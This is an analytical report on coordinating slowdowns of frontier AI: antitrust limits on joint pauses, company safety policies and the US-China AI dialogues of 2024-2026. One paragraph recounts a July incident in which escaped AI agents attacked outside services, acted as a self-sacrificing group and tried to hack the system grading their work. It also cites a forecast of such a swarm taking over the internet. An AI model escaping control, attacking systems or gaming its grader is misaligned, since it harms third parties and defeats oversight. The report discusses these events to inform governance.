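Companies can influence some of these factors. For example, a two-week pause exposes a company to less risk than a year-long one, and inspections reduce what a company could gain by cheating. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the development process to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

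They assume that being first is valuable, though they accept that latecomers sometimes do better by learning from the leader, which would leave less reason to race. They also point out that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing to build better products. That is true of shared tests and incident warnings, but a pause restricts that competition, so it raises much greater legal problems.

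### What companies had done by 2025

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was to state what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or deploy the model. The 16 included China's Zhipu AI as well as the leading American developers, and four more companies joined later.

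In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published policies. One of the 12, Elon Musk's xAI, had published only a draft, and it later missed its own deadline for a final version. Publishing a policy also demanded little, since each company set its own limits and nobody had the power to enforce them. The same month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Google called the release experimental, but 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its commitments.

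Several developers' policies let them relax their safeguards if rivals do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, the company must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards. Such clauses limit a careful company's losses, but they also let one careless developer lower standards across the industry.

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, observes that the charter doesn't define such a project or say what counts as "close". OpenAI would also have to work out the details with its competitor, and the resulting agreement might be illegal.

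The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds outside safety research and in March 2025 announced an agreement to share information between members, although it has revealed little about how the agreement works. OpenAI and Anthropic went further that year and ran their own safety tests on each other's models. The tests covered only models that were already public, so they could find faults but couldn't stop a dangerous release.

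### From an offer to pause to a plan for pacing

In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the essay's main offer. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". It wanted developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. It saw little value in pausing alone, because that would mainly change which developer was in the lead.

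In the July incident described earlier, OpenAI's escaped models attacked services including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that the agents worked as a devoted group, with some sacrificing themselves for its success, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, and other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious incidents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the entire internet. That is only a forecast, but the incidents gave developers a concrete example of a shared danger.

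*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter on automated AI research described earlier, appeared the same month. Employees have some influence because companies compete to hire them. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

On 12 September, Amodei published the three-step plan described earlier, in the first of two essays on pacing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would permanently let outsiders examine its safety practices. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He also acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support.

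Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

The White House preferred a voluntary approach that did not require a slowdown. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump and six AI companies had signed an agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding.

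Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, responded in November with five principles for a federal law:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- developers must accept testing and auditing
- outside evaluators must have access similar to an employee's
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement
- government and industry must pace the frontier.

Anthropic also acted on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law might require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next.

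Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Giving up that much time is better evidence of restraint than a promise, though outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic's schedule would otherwise have been.

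The November essay also makes the earlier offer harder to interpret, because in it Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. A slowdown is compatible with that view, but a rival could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would still join a full pause.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind both essays, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In this strategy, a successful company shows that careful development is possible and pushes others to copy it. Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate. Amodei accepts that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, but thinks it gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals.

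### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning that a court will condemn them without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell new models.

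The risk depends on how companies organise the pause. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Testers check a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
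5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | Who decides to pause | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pause** | Each developer, under public pressure | Low | The developers have made no agreement |
| **Shared auditor** | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Intermediate | One developer's failed test still stops its rivals' work |
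| **Formal agreement** | Developers that have promised each other to pause | High, possibly illegal per se | Competitors have agreed to limit output |
| **Legal requirement** | The government | None from obeying the law | Compliance with a law isn't a conspiracy |

Using a shared auditor might lead a court to apply the rule of reason, especially if the tests were objective and left the auditor no discretion. Courts have also hesitated to apply the per se rule to kinds of agreement they have rarely seen.

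Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to use safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it contradicted the Sherman Act's basic assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the companies, but the companies would be taking that risk without a clear precedent.

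Companies may avoid cooperating even if they would probably win in court. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, and successful plaintiffs can usually claim three times their losses. If a pause cost customers $100 million, the companies could owe $300 million as well as years of legal fees.

Fear of breaking competition law may discourage lawful projects. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most joint testing and incident reporting. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over exemptions suggests.

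### Why an effective pause proves an agreement

The features that make a pause reliable would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement:

| Feature | Why the pause needs it | What it suggests to a court |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment** | Each company can rely on the others | Competitors made promises to one another |
| **Notice of failed tests** | The others know when to stop | They shared information to coordinate their output |
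| **Verification** | Nobody can secretly continue | They monitored each other's output |
| **Penalties** | Cheating doesn't pay | They enforced the promises |

Price-fixing cartels need the same features, since each member is tempted to undercut the others. Economists use repeated games like those described earlier to explain how cartels hold together. A court looking only at the structure of a pause might therefore have trouble distinguishing it from a cartel.

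Companies might avoid this problem by pacing themselves without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, self-interest alone can lead each firm to slow down if it can see its rivals doing the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors doesn't by itself show a conspiracy. Each company could therefore publish reliable evidence of its own pace, watch what others published and decide for itself. Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit will also need more than several companies' public statements in favour of slowing down.

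This route has limits too, because the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used an investor call to tell its main rival how their price war could end. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic made its offer in an essay about catastrophic risk that also called for public debate. Still, a company's lawyers would probably worry if it publicly named the terms on which it would hold back.

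### Ways to make cooperation lawful

| Remedy | Would it protect a joint pause? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency guidance** | Partly | Doesn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| **Narrow exemption** | Yes, if Congress wrote it to cover pauses | Could protect ordinary collusion |
| **Law requiring a pause** | Yes | Hard to pass and keep up to date |
| **Fee-charging intermediary** | No, since it arranges the sharing of resources | Could speed up the race |

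Guidance is the quickest remedy because it doesn't need Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies later opened a public inquiry into whether to replace them, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work.

Copying the old guidelines would not be enough. Their "safety zone" covered partners with no more than 20% of a market, or joint research projects with at least three independent rivals. An agreement that included most frontier developers would probably fail both tests. New guidance would need to specify when the agencies would judge an AI safety agreement under the rule of reason.

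Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating how the department would probably respond to a particular plan. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance or letters of this kind would help. The Chamber represents businesses and quotes the experts anonymously, so this is only rough evidence of professional opinion. One expert warned that agencies lack both the authority and the expertise to weigh safety against competition, as the engineers' case suggests.

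An exemption could build on a 1993 law that encourages joint research. Under that law, courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason, and companies that register can limit damages to the actual loss. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products. Felstead suggests extending it to pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to review.

The Law Reform Institute has drafted a different exemption, based on a 2015 law about sharing warnings of cyberattacks. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce risks from frontier models, and let federal agencies ask a court to stop abuses. The wording fits incident warnings well but doesn't clearly cover a promise to stop training.

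A law requiring developers to pause when their models reached a dangerous level would largely remove the antitrust problem. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies can lobby for such a law together, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. Until it passes, guidance would help most with testing and incident reports, which are easier to defend than a pause.

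Protection under American law would also not apply abroad. The European Union and other jurisdictions enforce their own competition laws against companies that do business in their markets, so a worldwide pause might need their approval too.

### An intermediary that charges for cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that would help AI companies share computing power, data and research. Because sharing would speed up their work, the intermediary would charge a fee, known as a Pigouvian tax, equal to the extra harm expected from having less time for safety. The money would fund alignment research to try to close Tan's "suicide region", in which companies deploy AI even though they expect a net loss.

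Closing the region could be difficult. Suppose the deployment cost is 10 and the cost of ruin is 200, as in the earlier example of Tan's model, but the runner-up gets 10% of the value. If the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the suicide region runs from 15.6 to 69.4. Kapelko's formula implies that it closes only when the chance of safety reaches about 99.4%.

The right fee might also be more than companies would pay. Suppose each company's AI is worth 40 and grows in value by 10% a year, and that reaching the 80% chance of safety takes five years of safety research. A deal that raised two companies' combined value by 10% would gain them 8, but the fee would be about 26, by this report's calculation from Kapelko's formula. Kapelko expects the gains to far exceed any reasonable fee, but that is least likely when a disaster would do great harm, which is when the fee matters most.

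The research must also improve safety without making AI much more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of it also makes AI much more capable, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work. And since the intermediary would give rivals a way to exchange valuable technology, it would need antitrust guidance of its own.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets public rules to serve its own interests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building defences against competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation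 and permission to agree on limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

The suspicion is reasonable, because during a pause established companies could save the cost of training new models while still charging customers for the old ones, and newcomers might be unable to catch up. Safety rules can also favour large companies. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 20% at one with $100 million.

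Defenders of pacing can reply that a company may benefit from a rule that also protects the public. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, described earlier, shows why firms might sincerely want limits that bind everyone. A rule's terms are better evidence of whether it serves the public than the motives of those who asked for it. Congress could apply limits only to frontier developers, set an end date, forbid discussion of prices, and require companies to redirect the computing power they free up to safety research, which an ordinary cartel would have little interest in doing.

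Amodei's November proposals answer part of the charge. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies that obey the federal law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company trying to avoid responsibility would not ask for those terms, though it might if it wanted protection from competitors.

The charge of capture is therefore much stronger against a broad exemption, which would let companies choose their own limits, than against a law that sets the limits publicly. Even with such a law, safety and competition would conflict somewhat, because in several of the models described earlier a race with fewer developers is usually safer, whereas competition authorities generally want more competitors.

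### How firms limit what governments can sign

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at the international level, and each has to win enough support for the result at the domestic level. Putnam called the agreements that could win this support a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

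Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how long to pause frontier training. Chinese leaders will accept any pause of 6 to 12 months, but think a shorter one isn't worth the inspections. American companies' legal position affects what Washington can offer, as these invented figures show:

| Situation in the United States | Longest pause with enough support at home | Possible agreements |
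|---|---|---|
| Companies fear lawsuits and cheating by domestic rivals | 4 months | None |
| Agencies issue guidance that reduces the legal risk | 8 months | 6 to 8 months |
| A law binds every American developer | 12 months | 6 to 12 months |

AI companies can shrink the American win-set by lobbying Congress, warning of lost jobs or investment, or challenging new rules in court. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority can block it. But companies can also enlarge the win-set, since politicians may find it easier to support limits that the leading developers say they can accept. Governments also need the companies' expertise and access to their data centres to verify an agreement.

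A small win-set can help a negotiator. An American president who told Beijing that Congress would never accept a longer pause might get better terms. The danger is involuntary defection, Putnam's term for when a government makes a promise it intends to keep but can't get the support at home to carry it out. If the White House agreed to a pause and Congress then refused to pass the necessary law, Beijing might find it hard to tell this from deliberate cheating.

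China's leaders have more direct control over their companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. The Communist Party has branches inside many private companies, and developers must register many public AI services with the authorities. Chinese competition law also lets companies defend some agreements as serving the public interest, if they meet certain conditions.

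Beijing could therefore probably order a pause faster than Washington could. By Putnam's reasoning, this could weaken China's bargaining position, because its negotiators can't as easily claim that opposition at home prevents them from making concessions. Chinese leaders still face domestic pressures. They need private companies for growth and jobs, and they eased their campaign against technology companies as the economy weakened. Local governments also compete to attract AI companies and may be slow to enforce a limit that hurts those companies.

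Close control also makes China's promises harder for outsiders to trust. A government that can order every company to stop can also tell one of them to continue in secret, and that company's employees would have little protection if they told an inspector. American companies can resist their government more openly, so a pause is harder to arrange there, but it is also more difficult to hide a breach.

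## Opening talks and judging what Washington and Beijing have agreed

Rivals that distrust each other are unlikely to begin with a treaty on frontier AI. One of them has to make a first move that it can make without serious harm if the other doesn't reciprocate, and the other has to learn more from that move than from a promise. Research on how the Cold War rivals began to cooperate gives some tests for the talks that the United States and China have held since 2024.

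### Small steps and costly signals

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a government start by making small concessions. It announces each one in advance, invites the rival to reciprocate, and carries it out on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. The concessions should be easy to check and too small to endanger the country. If the rival reciprocates, the next one can be larger. Unlike tit for tat, Osgood's method has the government keep making concessions for a while even if the rival doesn't reciprocate, because a suspicious rival may take the first one for a trick.

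On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. This supports Osgood's method, but other things helped too. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and each had recently finished a large series of tests, so they gave up less than usual by halting.

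The political scientist Andrew Kydd explained in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a concession ought to persuade a rival when it is a costly signal, meaning a move that a sincere party would make and an insincere one would not. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing, but American officials dismissed the move because the Soviet Union had just completed a round of tests. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. This was much harder to dismiss, because a government planning to attack western Europe would have needed those divisions.

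### When is a signal costly enough?

In this invented example, a sincere government values a joint pause 20 points more than a race. An insincere one gains nothing from a joint pause, but gains 9 points for each year it races in secret while its rival holds back. Either type of government can open with a visible concession, such as delaying a frontier model. Both think there is a 50% chance that the rival will respond by holding back, so each would accept a loss of up to half of what it hopes to gain.

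| Time before the rival notices cheating | Most an insincere government would spend | Most a sincere government would spend | Concessions that prove sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.25 | 10 | Those costing 2.25 to 10 |
| 1 year | 4.5 | 10 | Those costing 4.5 to 10 |
| 2 years | 9 | 10 | Those costing 9 to 10 |
| 3 years | 13.5 | 10 | None |

Better verification lets a government prove its sincerity with a smaller concession, because a government that plans to cheat has less to gain from deceiving its rival. If cheating would go unnoticed for three years, an insincere government would be willing to concede more than a sincere one, so no concession would be convincing.

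Distrust also affects how large the concession should be. If the sender sees only a 20% chance of a response, and cheating takes a year to notice, the two limits fall to 1.8 and 4. A concession of 3 would then prove sincerity. But the rival may not know how doubtful the sender is. If it assumes that the sender saw a 50% chance, it will expect a concession of at least 4.5 and treat 3 as a trick. Two sincere governments could therefore fail to reassure each other. Osgood's advice to keep making concessions helps because small ones add up, though a doubtful government may give up too soon.

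AI developers and governments would also have trouble showing how much they had given up in a concession. A rival can't easily tell whether a company delayed a model out of caution or because the training went badly, whereas it can count tank divisions as they leave. Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors would be a clearer signal.

### Unofficial talks between scientists

Scientists can explore terms that officials aren't ready to discuss. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismic instruments near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. American seismologists were working there two years before the governments ran the joint experiment described earlier.

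The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought leading Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its creators. In Venice that September, they called for governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify. Participants and signatories have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China.

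The dialogues have shown that scientists from rival countries can agree on a list of dangers, which is a useful start. They are much weaker evidence that governments can agree, because a scientist gives up little by signing a statement and can't commit anyone else to it.

Other unofficial talks address the official talks more directly. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, about practical steps.

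### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later testified for Anthropic, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

The two governments published separate accounts of the talks and issued no joint statement. The American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

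Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise covers only the final decision, so either country can still use AI to detect an attack or advise its commanders, and a leader could launch missiles because of an AI system's mistake.

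### Beijing and Washington, 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. On the wider relationship, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a shared aim of "strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the term. Washington emphasised deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the relationship.

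The AI talks began within the trade negotiations. In September, CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had led their sides in the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, in New York. Bessent wanted the two countries to develop protocols for the main dangers. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he named runaway AI agents and non-state actors as dangers, and expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

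Putting trade officials in charge helps because they can offer changes to tariffs or chip controls in return for progress on AI, but it also means a trade dispute could halt the safety talks. The two officials would also need help from the armed forces and from experts on frontier models.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ in small but awkward ways:

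| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **What the channel covers** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text kept "AI". Because researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, a future official could argue that the channel did not cover an accident with an ordinary model. Berkowitz also noted that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

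The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Associated Press described the Chinese statement as one page with few details and judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

### Shenzhen, and the round due in November

Bessent described the American aims for the next stage in a speech in New York on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". At the same event, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship and for both sides to manage their differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*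 (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on renting AI chips abroad took effect. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump suggested more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

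The most specific claim about AI came from Bessent the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", a much narrower rule that might allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small operation. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI at all. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

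BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's quoted remarks include that phrase, so the report is weak evidence of a separate agreement.

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, but neither he nor Xinhua described a separate session afterwards. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November round, or officials may have met privately. By early December, there was no public sign that the governments had agreed on testing methods,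 a definition of an incident or rules for the channel.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could settle the question of the missing round there, although they also have tariffs and the trade truce to discuss.

### What each side wants

The American government wants to reduce some dangers without giving up its lead. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect that lead, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Bessent presents American leadership as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also holds American companies responsible for their own systems, and said after the July incident that they could slow down whenever they liked.

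Bessent has also claimed that China would not pause. If he is right, a joint pause is impossible and the United States would bear all the disadvantages of stopping alone. But Washington could test the claim by offering a conditional limit like the one suggested earlier. Neither government is publicly known to have offered one.

China's main demand is that Washington separate real security threats from ordinary competition. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published a week before the Shenzhen meeting, accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Beijing also objects to groups that exclude it. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokeswoman rejected ideological divisions and closed circles in AI when asked about the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November.

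The demand to separate security from competition is hard to meet because the same advanced chips can train both a shopping assistant and a cyberweapon. An American official could therefore sincerely defend nearly every chip control as a security measure. China's restrictions on rare earth exports raise a similar problem. It would be more practical for each government to list the specific controls it would relax and what it wanted in return.

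Even then, the United States would have to offer to give up something it valued. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy with a licence, because China is developing its own chips. By offering to sell more H200s, Washington would be giving up little and would probably not persuade anyone.

China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum. In September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether a channel limited to safety warnings meant that Beijing had accepted the American approach. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that the spokesman Guo Jiakun restated the UN's role and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue. This suggests that Beijing regards the bilateral dialogue as compatible with the UN's role.

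Both governments say that humans should stay in control of AI, and both want to stop its malicious use. These are the easiest subjects for early cooperation because neither side would have to accept being behind the other.

Each side has also suspected that warnings about AI's dangers are a trick to help the other. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump at first dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. A government that believes this will treat a warning as a hostile act, so even a costly signal becomes harder to interpret.

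### Views from Chinese scholars and commentators

After the May summit, researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, similarly told the Associated Press in September that the leaders' friendship matters, but that regular work by officials and crisis arrangements could make stability last longer.

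Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar who teaches at Peking University, is more critical of the September agreement's limits. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the Caixin commentary mentioned above, he argues that an incident channel is a good first step but helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and he sees current American policy as an obstacle. His argument is strong. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods covers part of it, but developers would still be free to ignore those methods.

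Other Chinese commentators distrust American motives. Asia Times (2026) summarised claims in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and that further controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) was more favourable to the dialogue. It proposed that the two countries discuss the limits of AI's use, how to keep systems controllable and how to respond to sudden dangers, but warned that technology and trade barriers would raise costs for both.

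These views show what Chinese writers can comfortably publish, and most are close to official policy. They reveal less about what Chinese leaders would concede in private.

### Judging the agreements

A promise is more likely to change behaviour if it binds the parties, someone can check it, the parties must give something up, and a particular person has to carry it out. The table applies these four tests to each step.

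| Step | Does it bind? | Can it be checked? | Does it cost anything? | Who carries it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva talks, May 2024** | No | Only that they took place | Officials' time | Two delegations, with no second round |
| **Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024** | Politically, not legally | No | Little | Nobody named publicly |
| **Agreement to talk, May 2026** | No | Yes, since talks followed | Little | He and Bessent, by September |
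| **AI dialogue, September 2026** | No | Only whether rounds take place | Little | He and Bessent |
| **Incident channel, September 2026** | No published duty to report | Partly, if a hidden incident later comes to light | Possibly, since a warning admits a failure | Nobody named publicly |
| **Human involvement in military AI, November 2026** | No published text | No | Little now, but more if automated forces prove faster | Nobody named publicly |

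The 2026 talks are better organised than those of 2024, because they have lead officials and a schedule. But neither government has agreed to delay or limit any model, and no step in the table required a sacrifice large enough to deter an insincere government. The American move that required the largest sacrifice that autumn was the new chip rule, which worked against cooperation. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new controls could test the improvement in relations.

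Nonbinding promises can help two parties who both want to cooperate and only need to choose the same plan. They are less useful between rivals, for a reason the economist Robert Aumann identified in 1990. In the stag hunt described at the start, even a state that has decided to race does better if its rival holds back. It would therefore promise restraint whatever it planned to do, so its rival learns little from the promise.

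The incident channel depends less on this kind of trust. A country whose AI agents have escaped and are attacking foreign networks has a selfish reason to say so, because its rival might otherwise retaliate. But the rival might not answer the call.

### How hotlines fail

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, a text link, in 1963, and it was useful in its first serious crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to the scene. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were flying there, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

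American and Chinese leaders have had their own hotline since 1998, but it has a poor record. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin, who didn't speak to him for about a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who wouldn't take their calls.

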